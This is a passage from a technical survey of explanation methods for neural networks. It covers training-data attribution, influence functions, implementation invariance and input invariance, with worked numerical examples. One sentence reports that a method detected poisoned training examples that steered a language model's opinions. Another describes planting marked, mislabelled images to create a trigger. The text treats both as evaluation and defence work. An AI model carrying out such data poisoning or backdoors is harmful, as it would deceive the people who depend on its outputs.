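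A more basic obstacle is that an attribution explains a single output. A tag that is absent from the picture plays no direct part in that output, so even a perfect attribution would not mark it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown faults, and proposes a score for this ability that can be compared across all types of explanation.

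The 2022 study then showed 200 people either a sound or a faulty dog-breed classifier, and warned only some of them about possible misleading signals. Besides SmoothGrad, it tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes, and a ranking of training images by their influence on the prediction. The table gives the median recommendation on the same 1-to-5 scale.

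| Explanation shown | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its rating from 4 to 3. The influential training images also lowered the rating to 3, but they did the same for the sound classifier.

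### Explanations that name training examples

Instead of scoring pixels, an explanation can point to the training examples behind an output. The usual definition of an example's influence is the leave-one-out effect: remove the example, train again, and measure how much the loss on the output in question changes. For a large data set this would take far too many training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate the effect without retraining:

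I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here z is a training example, z′ is the case to be explained, and L is the loss. The gradients are with respect to the weights, not the input. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The rightmost factor, ∇L(z), describes how the example pulls on the weights. H⁻¹ turns that pull into a shift of the weights, which is larger in directions where the training loss is flat. Multiplying by ∇L(z′) gives the effect of the shift on z′. Dividing by the number of training examples estimates how much the loss on z′ would rise if z were missing, so a positive score means that z helped.

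In a simple example, a model has a single weight θ, which it predicts for every case, and its loss is half the squared error. Training on the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 gives their mean, θ = 4, and H is 1. For a test value of 5, the test gradient is 4 − 5 = −1. The training value 10 has the gradient 4 − 10 = −6, so its influence is 6 and the predicted rise in test loss from removing it is 6/4 = 1.5. Retraining without it gives θ = 2 and raises the test loss by 4, from 0.5 to 4.5. For the training value 3, the predicted change is −0.25 and the actual change is −0.28. The formula assumes a small shift in θ, so it works for typical examples but can be far off for outliers.

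The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate this assumption, and that the standard remedies shift the result away from the leave-one-out effect. Several simpler scores avoid the Hessian. Grad-Dot takes the dot product of the two gradients, Grad-Cos takes the cosine of the angle between them, and TracIn adds up Grad-Dot over several stages of training.

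#### Minimal tests

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposes three minimal tests for methods that explain a prediction with similar training examples. The first applies weight randomisation to the ranking of the examples. The second, the identical class test, requires the top-ranked example to belong to the class that the model predicted. The third, the identical subclass test, uses a model trained on two large classes made by randomly merging the original ones, and requires the top-ranked example to come from the same original class as the test case.

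The tests covered six data sets of images, text and tabular data. All the gradient-based scores passed the weight-randomisation test. Comparing the raw inputs failed that test because it doesn't involve the model. The table shows average success rates on the other two tests.

| Score | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.70 | 0.40 |
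| Grad-Cos | 0.996 | 0.75 |
| Cosine between raw inputs | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Influence functions did worse than a comparison that ignores the model. Hanawa and colleagues traced this to a few training examples with very large gradients. Suppose the test gradient has length 1. A closely related example whose gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the test gradient gets a Grad-Dot score of 0.9. A nearly unrelated one with length 20 and a cosine of 0.05 gets 1.0 and ranks higher. The same few examples therefore kept ranking highly regardless of the test case. Grad-Cos avoids this problem because it ignores gradient length.

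As Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge, the two class tests measure whether an explanation is plausible to users. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, object that these tests can mislead, because a model that separates cats from everything else learns from examples of both, and the most influential example may well not be a cat. A method that picks a random training example of the predicted class would also pass the identical class test perfectly.

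A more direct check is to plant errors in the training data. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes how Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the training examples and showed that influence functions can help find the mislabelled examples.

#### Retraining with another random seed

An explanation that identifies an example as important should ideally identify the same example after retraining on the same data. Karthikeyan and Søgaard tested this with small convolutional networks that tell handwritten zeros from ones. They changed only the random initial weights, keeping the data and their order fixed, and compared the influence scores from pairs of networks. Two lists of the most influential tenth of the examples would share 10 per cent of their members by chance.

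| Method | Correlation of scores | Overlap of the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 19% |
| Influence functions | 0.02 | 26% |
| TracIn | 0.78 | 56% |
| Grad-Cos | 0.96 | 55% |

Even for Grad-Cos, which had an almost perfect correlation, nearly half of the top examples changed. Changing the order of the data or the batch size also altered the lists. The result for leave-one-out retraining matters most, because influence functions are supposed to estimate this quantity. A method could reproduce it exactly for one network and still rank mostly different examples at the top for the next.

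Leave-one-out can also miss examples that matter as a group. For the three points on a straight line, removing any one leaves the fitted line unchanged, so each has an influence of 0, even though together they determine the line.

Karthikeyan and Søgaard recommend averaging the scores over many networks. For Grad-Cos, the overlap was 62 per cent between single networks that differed in both initial weights and data order, and 89 per cent between averages of 20 networks. For influence functions, it stayed at 29 per cent. Stable scores can still be inaccurate. In another test, they added a mark to some training images and gave these the wrong label, so that the network learned to misclassify any image with the mark. On a data set of handwritten letters, a method called representer point selection had an overlap of 83 per cent after averaging, but it failed to identify the marked images as the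 cause of the errors.

Whether the instability is a fault depends on the question. An explanation of why one particular network made an error concerns a single training run, so it may rightly differ for another run. But someone deciding which data to delete before the next run needs an answer that holds across runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) takes the second view. It treats the trained model as a random draw and looks for the example whose removal would most change the distribution of possible models.

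In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) define influence using a hypothesis test. An example is influential to the extent that one can tell from the results of training whether it was in the data. They show why an average effect is not enough. Suppose that removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten. The average effect is the same, but someone who will retrain once should delete the first, while someone who will retrain many times and keep the best model should delete the second. Their method estimates influence from a single training run, and on the language model Llama-3.1-8B it reliably detected poisoned examples that steered the model's opinions.

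### Attribution to data in language models

Retraining a language model is so expensive that researchers can check only a few predictions against retrained models. *MAGIC* (2025) defines the goal as a function that predicts a model's output from the choice of training data. This is a demanding form of the dependence criterion, because the explanation has to predict how the output will change when the data change.

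The linear datamodeling score measures how well an attribution method predicts the effect of changing the training data. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) trained a model on each of 100 random subsets of the training data. For every test case, it ranked the 100 models by their actual loss and by the loss that the attribution predicted, then correlated the two rankings. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes other benchmarks that require no retraining and check whether the attribution method ranks known supporting examples, such as texts that state a fact, above other training examples.

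*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared data attribution methods on selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased text, and tracing facts. No method was best on all three tasks, and the results were sensitive to evaluation design. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting data.

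Methods for estimating influence disagree partly because they estimate different quantities. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a simple classifier of Fashion MNIST images whose training has a single best solution, so they could compute influence exactly. Even then, removing examples gave a different ranking from increasing their weight, and measuring the effect on the loss gave a different ranking from measuring the effect on the class score. The most influential example for an output therefore depends on what is measured, how the data are changed and how the model is retrained or updated.

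Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on language models with data they could control:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and find all the training sentences that contain it.
2. Train one model on all the data and another without those sentences.
3. Keep the test cases that only the full model gets right, since it must have learned these from the removed sentences.
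4. Check whether the influence scores of the full model single out those sentences.

They used three ways of approximating the Hessian and models similar to GPT-2, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The sentences with high scores were relevant on average, but not all of them contained the property itself. The number that did varied with the setting, as did the way the others were related to the property.

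Sindlinger and colleagues also review earlier results on tracing facts. In one study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, a text supporting the fact was among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. In another, BM25, a standard keyword search, was better than an influence method at finding texts that state the fact. But BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would give the same answer for a model that had never learned the fact. A text that states a fact may not be the one the model learned it from, and only retraining can show whether it is.

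### Data supplied to the explanation method

Computing Shapley values requires the model's expected output when some features are unknown. Software commonly estimates this by filling in the missing features from a background sample B, often taken from the training data. The explanation is then E(θ, x, B), which can change with B even if the model and the input stay the same. Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 tests include a related method called expected gradients, which is integrated gradients with a reference input averaged over the training set.

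In a linear model, the averages in B serve as the reference input. Suppose a bank's score rises by 0.1 for every thousand pounds of income, and an applicant earns 40,000 pounds. Income contributes +1 if B contains all applicants, who earn 30,000 on average, but −1 if B contains only successful applicants, who earn 50,000 on average. Both numbers are correct, but they compare the applicant with different groups, so a report of Shapley values should state the background sample.

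The attribution also depends on which applicants happen to be chosen for B. If incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000 pounds and B contains 100 randomly chosen applicants, the average income in B has a standard error of 2,000 pounds. The attribution then has a standard error of 0.2, even though the model is known exactly.

For other models, both the averages and the combinations of values in B affect the result. For example, for f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), each feature has a Shapley value of 0.25 if B consists of (0, 0) and (1, 1), but 0.5 if B consists of (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both features average ½ in each case.

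A badly chosen background can hide a fault. Suppose a network relies on a hospital tag, and every X-ray in the background B has the same tag in the same place. Replacing the tag with a value from B changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0. If the background X-rays were untagged, the Shapley value would reflect the tag's full effect on the output.

A dependence test should use the same background sample for both models. This is easy in the label-randomisation test, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the images. But if one network was trained on clothing and the other on digits, and each is explained using a background from its own training data, the attributions could differ even if the two networks computed the same function.

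## Implementation invariance: same function, same explanation

The invariance criterion for attributions, called implementation invariance, requires functionally equivalent networks to receive identical attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues derive it from the purpose of an attribution, which is to assign credit or blame for an output to the input features. This purpose concerns only inputs and outputs, so how the network computes the output should make no difference.

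If a network has more weights than its function requires, several settings of the weights can produce the same function, and the random starting weights can affect which one training reaches. Without implementation invariance, a user could then get a different explanation because of the starting weights, even though every output would be the same.

Only methods that use the network's internal layers can violate the axiom.

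### Derivatives and finite differences

Backpropagation works through the layers too, yet the gradient satisfies the axiom because of the chain rule. If the hidden units h₁ to hₘ lie between the input xᵢ and the output y, then

∂y/∂xᵢ = Σₖ (∂y/∂hₖ) · (∂hₖ/∂xᵢ).

The hidden units appear only on the right side of the equation. The left side is the slope of the whole function, so a network with different hidden units that computes the same function must give the same sum. Gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients combine gradients taken at one or more inputs, so they also give the same explanation for both networks.

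Sundararajan and colleagues describe DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as using ratios of finite differences, or "discrete gradients", for which the chain rule does not hold in general. It does hold when there is only one quantity at each step:

Δy/Δx = (Δy/Δh) · (Δh/Δx),

because Δh cancels. The trouble starts when two inputs meet at a nonlinear unit. The ratio at that unit depends on their combined change, and the network's design determines what happens to each input's change before the two meet.

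### One function, two attributions

Sundararajan and colleagues prove the point with two small networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The only difference is that f subtracts 1 after the first ReLU and g subtracts it before. If x₁ is at least 1, both networks have x₁ − 1 at this stage. If x₁ is less than 1, f has a negative number and g has 0. Subtracting ReLU(x₂) can't make either positive, so both outputs are 0. The networks therefore give the same output for every input.

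Both networks output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the reference input (0, 0). Integrated gradients follows the path (3t, t) from the reference to the input, with t running from 0 to 1. The output stays at 0 until t = ½, so the gradient is (0, 0) up to that point and (1, −1) after it. The average gradient is therefore (½, −½), and multiplying by the changes of 3 and 1 gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5). This calculation uses only the function, so the attributions are the same for both networks.

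DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses the ratio of output change to input change at each ReLU:

| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| First ReLU for x₁ | 0→3 becomes 0→3, ratio 1 | −1→2 becomes 0→2, ratio ⅔ |
| First ReLU for x₂ | 0→1 becomes 0→1, ratio 1 | 0→1 becomes 0→1, ratio 1 |
| Final ReLU | −1→1 becomes 0→1, ratio ½ | 0→1 becomes 0→1, ratio 1 |
| Attribution of x₁ | 3 × 1 × ½ = 1.5 | 3 × ⅔ × 1 = 2 |
| Attribution of x₂ | −1 × 1 × ½ = −0.5 | −1 × 1 × 1 = −1 |

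In both networks, part of the change is lost because a ReLU's input starts below zero. In f, this happens at the final ReLU, after the inputs are combined, so it shrinks both attributions. In g, it happens on the branch for x₁, so it shrinks only x₁'s attribution.

Both attributions are complete, since each adds up to 1. The attribution (2, −1) is defensible on its own, because changing x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 2, and then changing x₂ lowers it to 1. The fault is that DeepLIFT gives f and g different attributions although they behave the same.

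The disagreement comes from covering the whole distance in one step. If we divide the path into three equal steps, apply the Rescale rule to each and add up the results, both networks get (1.5, −0.5). Sarpong and Commey cite Ancona and colleagues for the more general result that, for simple layered networks, the Rescale rule and integrated gradients coincide in the limit of small steps.

For LRP's ε-rule, the result depends on whether the constant −1 receives relevance. If it doesn't, the attributions are (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g, as with DeepLIFT. If it receives a share like any other contribution, both networks get (3, −1), the same as gradient times input. The rule is then invariant for this pair, but the two features' attributions add up to 2 instead of 1 because the remaining −1 is assigned to the constant.

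Sarpong and Commey list the Rescale rule and the standard LRP rules as implementation invariant in their summary of gradient methods, but as invariant only under certain conditions in their main comparison. The example supports the main comparison.

### From four axioms to path methods

Sundararajan and colleagues combine implementation invariance with three other axioms:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′).
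- Linearity: the attribution for a·f₁ + b·f₂ is a times the attribution for f₁ plus b times the attribution for f₂.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output receives 0.

They stated that only path methods satisfy all four. A path method picks a route γ from the reference input to the actual input and adds up each feature's effect along it:

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt.

Integrated gradients uses the straight line, but other routes divide the same total differently. For f = x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the straight line gives each feature ½. A route that changes x₁ first gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because x₁ has no effect while x₂ is 0. Changing x₂ first gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

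The dummy and linearity axioms imply that the attribution of xᵢ can depend on the model only through ∂f/∂xᵢ, as Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn proved in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022). If two models have the same slope in xᵢ everywhere, their difference doesn't depend on xᵢ. By the dummy axiom, xᵢ then gets 0 for the difference, so by linearity it gets the same attribution in both models. Adding up slopes along a path is a natural way to turn them into attributions with the right total.

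We can refer to "the attribution for f" in this argument only if the attribution method is implementation invariant. DeepLIFT gives two attributions for the function that f and g share, so a rule about sums of functions would be ambiguous. Lundstrom and colleagues build invariance into their definition of an attribution method, so it doesn't appear as a separate condition in their theorems.

### Corrections to the uniqueness claims

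The claim about path methods was false as stated. Sundararajan and colleagues took it from Friedman's theorem about sharing a project's cost among its users. In that setting, greater demand never lowers the cost, and nobody's share can be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues pointed out that neither condition holds for neural networks, whose outputs can fall as an input rises.

Without those conditions, the axioms also allow paths that double back. For f = x₁x₂, take a path that starts at (0, 0), goes once around the unit square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and then continues through (1, 0) to (1, 1). This path gives x₁ an attribution of −1 and x₂ an attribution of 2. The total is correct and the method satisfies all four axioms, but x₁ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output. No average over paths that always move towards the input could produce this result.

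To exclude such cases, Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions when moving features from their reference values towards their actual values never lowers the output. They proved that, for functions with continuous slopes, a method satisfies this axiom, completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is an average over paths along which no feature reverses direction. They showed that the result also holds for ReLU networks if the attribution exists and the paths don't run along the function's kinks.

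Shapley values belong to this family because they are the average over all paths that change one feature at a time. Singling out integrated gradients therefore requires a further condition. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed symmetry, which requires two features to receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the reference. They claimed that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always satisfies this condition. Lerma and Lucas found others that do too, since symmetry does not restrict how a path may bend when the two features have different values.

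*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) closed this gap by also requiring that the attribution stay the same when the units change and the model is adjusted to match. Among methods that use a single path that doesn't double back, only integrated gradients satisfies both conditions.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn found sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies among all attribution methods with a reference input. One set includes an axiom for products of powers. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2) with reference (0, 0), it requires x₁ to receive 100/101 of the output because x₁ accounts for 100 of the 101 factors. Shapley values give each feature half. Someone who thinks the two features contribute equally can reject this axiom, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method.

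#### Where the slope does not exist

Integrated gradients can also be undefined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂) with the input (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0). The whole path between them lies on the line x₁ = x₂, where the function has a kink and its partial derivatives don't exist.

Where the gradient is undefined, software still returns a number, which depends on the implementation. For example, we can write the maximum of x₁ and x₂ as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ or as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. Software commonly sets the slope of a ReLU at 0 to 0, so the first formula gives the attribution (0, 1) and the second gives (1, 0). Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom as a mathematical definition, but a program that computes it can violate the axiom at such points.

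### The same explanation settings

Implementation invariance concerns changes to the model while everything else stays fixed. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes this condition explicit. Its method accounts for features that influence others, as when a protein regulates a gene's activity. The user supplies a causal graph, which records what influences what, and a formula for each influence.

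For example, suppose a model's output is x₂, the activity of a gene, and x₁ is the amount of a protein that raises x₂ by 2 for each unit. The protein rises from 0 to 1 and the gene's activity from 0 to 3. Ordinary integrated gradients gives (0, 3), since the output depends directly only on x₂. When the attribution includes the causal link, x₁ gets credit for the 2 units of activity it caused and x₂ for the remaining 1, giving (2, 1). Removing the link from the graph would restore (0, 3), even though the model hasn't changed.

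Michiels and colleagues therefore require two equivalent models to have the same causal graph and the same formulas before comparing their attributions. They argue that this doesn't weaken the axiom, because the axiom means comparing models under one shared setup.

Their method deliberately gives up the dummy axiom, since it credits x₁ even though the model never uses it. An attribution can satisfy implementation invariance and still depend on more than what the model does. Here it also depends on the causal graph, which adds information about the world. Implementation invariance requires only that this information be the same for equivalent models.

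### The defence of layer-wise relevance propagation

Defenders of LRP argue that the gradients of deep networks are too noisy to be a good basis for explanations, and that a network's structure contains useful information that the gradient doesn't capture. Gradient noise grows with a network's depth, according to Sarpong and Commey, and Lundstrom and colleagues note that researchers usually blame it for noisy maps from integrated gradients. By passing relevance from layer to layer, LRP can trace how a network combines simple patterns into complex ones without depending on the slope at a single point.

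This defence accepts a trade-off without rejecting the axiom. It gives a reason to prefer LRP when gradients are noisy, but doesn't explain why f and g should receive different attributions. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022), which aims to improve LRP, calls implementation invariance desirable and treats its violation as a problem to solve.

Reducing the noise doesn't require giving up invariance either. Sarpong and Commey point out that SmoothGrad with signed values is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the model, so it depends only on the function. In the earlier example of 6·ReLU(x) with the ripple 0.001·sin(10,000x), averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 multiplies the ripple's part of the gradient by e⁻⁵⁰, which leaves a slope of 6 except close to x = 0. SmoothGrad requires many gradient computations instead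 of one backward pass, and someone has to choose the amount of noise.

The defenders are right that invariance alone doesn't make an explanation stable. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks, integrated gradients attributions can change disproportionately after a small change in the input. The maximum of two numbers is an extreme case. With reference (0, 0), the input (1, 0.99) has the attribution (1, 0), while (0.99, 1) has (0, 1). Shapley values are also implementation invariant, but between the same two inputs they change only from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505).

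A more fundamental objection is that credit may depend on how an output came about. For example, two circuits might each ring a bell if either of two sensors detects smoke. The first circuit checks sensor 1, and checks sensor 2 only if sensor 1 detects nothing. The other checks them in reverse order. If both sensors detect smoke, it is natural to say that sensor 1 set off the bell in the first circuit and sensor 2 set it off in the other, even though the circuits are functionally equivalent.

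That difference matters to someone asking about mechanism. But both circuits ring the bell in exactly the same situations, so the difference can't help anyone predict when it will ring or decide which sensor readings to change. The objection therefore doesn't undermine the axiom for explanations of input-output behaviour. An LRP map could still be useful evidence about mechanism, but its users would have to interpret it that way and not as showing what the output depends on.

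### Rewriting a network without changing its function

An experimenter can test the axiom by rewriting a network so that its function stays the same:

1. Change the weights or layers in a way that provably preserves every output.
2. Run both versions on many inputs to check that the outputs agree up to rounding error.
3. Explain the same inputs in both versions, with the same reference input, background sample and random seed.
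4. Compare the signed attributions directly.

Unlike the weight-randomisation test, this one has a definite right answer: no change apart from rounding error.

#### Reordering and rescaling units

The simplest way to rewrite a network without changing its function is to swap two hidden units along with all their incoming and outgoing weights. The gradient, DeepLIFT, LRP and Grad-CAM all add up contributions from the units, so the swap doesn't change their explanations. Testing with this swap mainly catches programming errors and explanations that refer to units by their position, such as a list of raw weights.

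Rescaling a ReLU unit, as in the one-unit network that computes 6·ReLU(x), is a slightly stronger test. The gradient stays the same. LRP's explanation also stays the same, because the unit's value grows by the factor by which its outgoing weight shrinks. The ε-rule is an exception because its small constant isn't rescaled. With ε = 0.1, a unit whose inputs add up to 1 passes on 1/1.1, or 91 per cent, of its relevance. If rescaling multiplies that sum by 100, the unit passes on 99.9 per cent.

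Some methods violate implementation invariance, including Eigen-CAM, which Sarpong and Commey cover in their survey. Eigen-CAM weights a layer's feature maps by their principal components, the directions in which the values vary most. If we multiply one feature map by 100 and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the change, that map will dominate the explanation, although the model's output is the same.

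Explanations that name training examples can also violate implementation invariance. For the one-unit network with squared-error loss, the Grad-Dot score of two positive inputs is proportional to u² + v², which is 13 for the weights (2, 3) but 37 for (6, 1), although both compute 6·ReLU(x). In a network with several units, rescaling one of them can change the ranking of the examples. This dependence on the weights is not clearly a fault, because Grad-Dot estimates the effect of a further training step, and that step would change the function by a different amount for the two pairs of weights.

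#### Merging layers

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation, which speeds up training. In a trained network, it multiplies each unit's value by one constant and adds another. Merging both constants into the weights and biases of a neighbouring layer leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

LRP can give very different results before and after such a merger. Suppose a layer computes x₁ − 3x₂ and batch normalisation multiplies the result by −1. For the input (1, 1), the output is 2. LRP's z⁺-rule passes relevance back only through positive contributions. If we apply it to the two steps separately, all the relevance goes back through the normalisation to x₁, the only positive term in x₁ − 3x₂, and the attribution is (2, 0). After the merger, the layer computes −x₁ + 3x₂, so all the relevance goes to x₂ and the attribution is (0, 2). The version with separate steps gives x₁ all the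 relevance even though x₁ lowers the output.

The ε-rule passes this test but can fail when batch normalisation follows a ReLU. Suppose two units each have the value 1, and the normalisation adds 1 to the second before the next layer sums them to get 3. If normalisation and summing remain separate steps, the units receive relevance 1 and 2. If the next layer's bias includes the added 1 instead, and biases receive no relevance, each unit receives 1.5.

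Users of LRP therefore have to decide how to treat batch normalisation layers. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) merges them with their neighbours, but notes that they can also be replaced with separate convolutions that act on one pixel at a time. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how to merge them when they come before or after the activation function.

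*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* calls such restructuring canonization and presents it as the way to overcome the lack of invariance. Canonization does give the same explanation for networks that differ only in whether these layers have been merged. But f and g contain no batch normalisation, so canonization leaves both unchanged, and their LRP attributions still differ. A complete repair would need a standard form for each set of equivalent networks, and a reason to believe that the attribution for that form is correct.

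#### Choosing a rewrite that can expose a fault

Guided backpropagation passes all the tests so far, including the comparison of f and g, but a different rewrite of f shows that it depends on the implementation. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that in f, the signal passed back to the ReLU for x₂ is always negative. Guided backpropagation blocks it, so x₂ gets 0 even where raising x₂ lowers the output. Replacing −ReLU(x₂) with −x₂ − ReLU(−x₂) leaves the function unchanged but adds a direct connection that bypasses the ReLU. At (3, 1), this changes guided backpropagation's result from (1, 0) to (1, −1).

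The table shows which rewrites change each method's attributions, assuming that ε is negligible and that biases receive no relevance in LRP. The last two columns are for the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0).

| Method | Reorder units | Rescale a unit | Merge batch normalisation | Replace f with g | Add a direct connection to f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, integrated gradients | same | same | same | same | same |
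| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | same | same | same | changes | same |
| LRP, ε-rule | same | same | can change | changes | same |
| LRP, z⁺-rule | same | same | can change | same | same |
| Guided backpropagation | same | same | same | same | changes |

Reordering and rescaling are the easiest rewrites to apply to a large network, but they don't reveal a violation in any of these methods. A method that passes every test in the table might still fail another, so proving that it satisfies the axiom requires an argument that covers every implementation, such as the one from the chain rule.

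## Changes to the input that should not change the explanation

A model can give the same output after someone stores a photograph in another number format, starts a heartbeat recording slightly later, or adds noise too faint to see. Whether the explanation should also stay the same depends on how the model behaves near each input and on what the explanation measures.

### Adding a constant to every input

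Image data can represent black as 0 and white as 1, or black as −1 and white as 0. A network built for one format needs only new biases to work with the other. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, turned this into a test:

1. Take a trained network whose first-layer units compute w·x + b.
2. Add the same vector m to every input.
3. Replace each first-layer bias b with b − w·m.
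4. Explain x in the original network and x + m in the adjusted one, and compare the results.

The shift cancels in the first layer, because w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b, so all later values stay the same. The two networks respond differently to the same input values, so they are not functionally equivalent and implementation invariance doesn't cover this case. Kindermans and colleagues propose a separate requirement, input invariance, which says that transforming the input should change the explanation only as far as it changes the model's response.

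For example, if a model has weights w = (2, 1) and no bias, the input is x = (1, 3) and the shift is m = (1, 1), then the new bias is −(2 + 1) = −3.

| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 3) | (2, 4) |
| Output | 2 + 3 = 5 | 4 + 4 − 3 = 5 |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 3) | (4, 4) |
| Integrated gradients, reference (0, 0) in both | (2, 3) | (4, 4) |
| Integrated gradients, reference shifted to (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |

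The gradient stays the same, but gradient times input changes from (2, 3) to (4, 4). The second feature therefore no longer scores higher than the first, although the model treats the two inputs alike.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a fully connected network that recognises MNIST digits with 98.3 per cent accuracy, shifting every pixel by −1.

| Method | Explanation after the shift |
|---|---|
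| Gradient, guided backpropagation, PatternNet | same |
| Gradient times input | changed |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero reference | changed |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | same |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, all-zero reference (equivalent to layer-wise relevance propagation, LRP) | changed |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution reference | same |

PatternNet and PatternAttribution use the training data to estimate which input patterns activate a unit. PatternAttribution derives its reference from the covariance of the data, which doesn't change when the inputs shift by a constant. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it averaged.

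The changes occur because the shift alters which pixels have a value of zero. Gradient times input gives a score of 0 to the black background in the original format. After the shift, it gives 0 to the white strokes of the digit, and the background can receive nonzero scores.

A shift that varies from pixel to pixel can do more damage. The black reference was a uniform image with the lowest pixel value in the data, so it followed a uniform shift but not one in the shape of a chequered box. It is even possible to choose the explanation in advance. To make gradient times input return a target map s for one input, set

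m = s/g − x

for each pixel, where g is that pixel's gradient and is not 0. In the example above, the target (10, 0) requires the shifted input (5, 0). The shift is then (4, −3), the new bias is −5, and the output is still 5.

Kindermans and colleagues did this with a hand-drawn cat, limiting the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit remained visible. The cat then appeared in the explanations from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with either reference, but PatternAttribution was unaffected. The researchers point out that a person would notice the cat but might not notice a similar manipulation in a model of sound or language.

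### Moving the reference input as well

*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) argues that the comparison is unfair if the reference input stays at zero while the other inputs shift. When Tan added the same uniform shift to the reference, integrated gradients gave the original explanation again.

This follows from the formula for any constant shift. Moving x and x′ by the same m leaves their difference unchanged, and the adjusted network has the same gradients along the shifted path as the original network had along the old one. Tan reports that a cross-shaped shift changed the explanation even when the reference moved with it. The formula rules this out, so something else in that experiment must have differed. Tan's theoretical account covers only uniform reference images, and no uniform image corresponds to the old reference after a cross-shaped shift.

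*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) states the general principle as an axiom called affine scale invariance. Changing a feature's unit or zero point should not change its attribution, provided that the model, the input and the reference all switch to the new scale. In the paper's example, temperature should get the same attribution whether the model uses Celsius or Fahrenheit.

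Suppose the output rises by 0.3 for each degree Celsius, the temperature is 20 °C and the reference is 10 °C. The attribution is 3. In Fahrenheit the two temperatures are 68 and 50, the slope is 0.3/1.8, and the attribution is again 3. If the reference is 0 on both scales, the attribution is 6 in Celsius and 11.3 in Fahrenheit, because 0 °F is about −18 °C. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) had already proved in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that the axiom holds for the Aumann–Shapley method of sharing costs, on which integrated gradients is based.

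Integrated gradients therefore fails the test because of an unstated choice of reference, not a fault in the method. In the shifted format, (0, 0) represents what used to be (−1, −1), so the two attributions compare the input with different references. Whoever reports such an attribution has to say what the reference represents as well as which numbers it contains.

Gradient times input measures every feature from 0, so it has no reference to adjust. This is a fault wherever 0 is an arbitrary point on the scale. Multiplying the gradient by x − x′ instead of x, where x′ is a reference input, would fix it.

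Stating the reference leaves open which one to use. Kindermans and colleagues also found that changing the reference visibly changed the maps integrated gradients gave for the same network and photograph. They suggest normalising the data to cancel a known shift, but add that this would not protect against every transformation.

### Symmetries: explanations that stay and explanations that move

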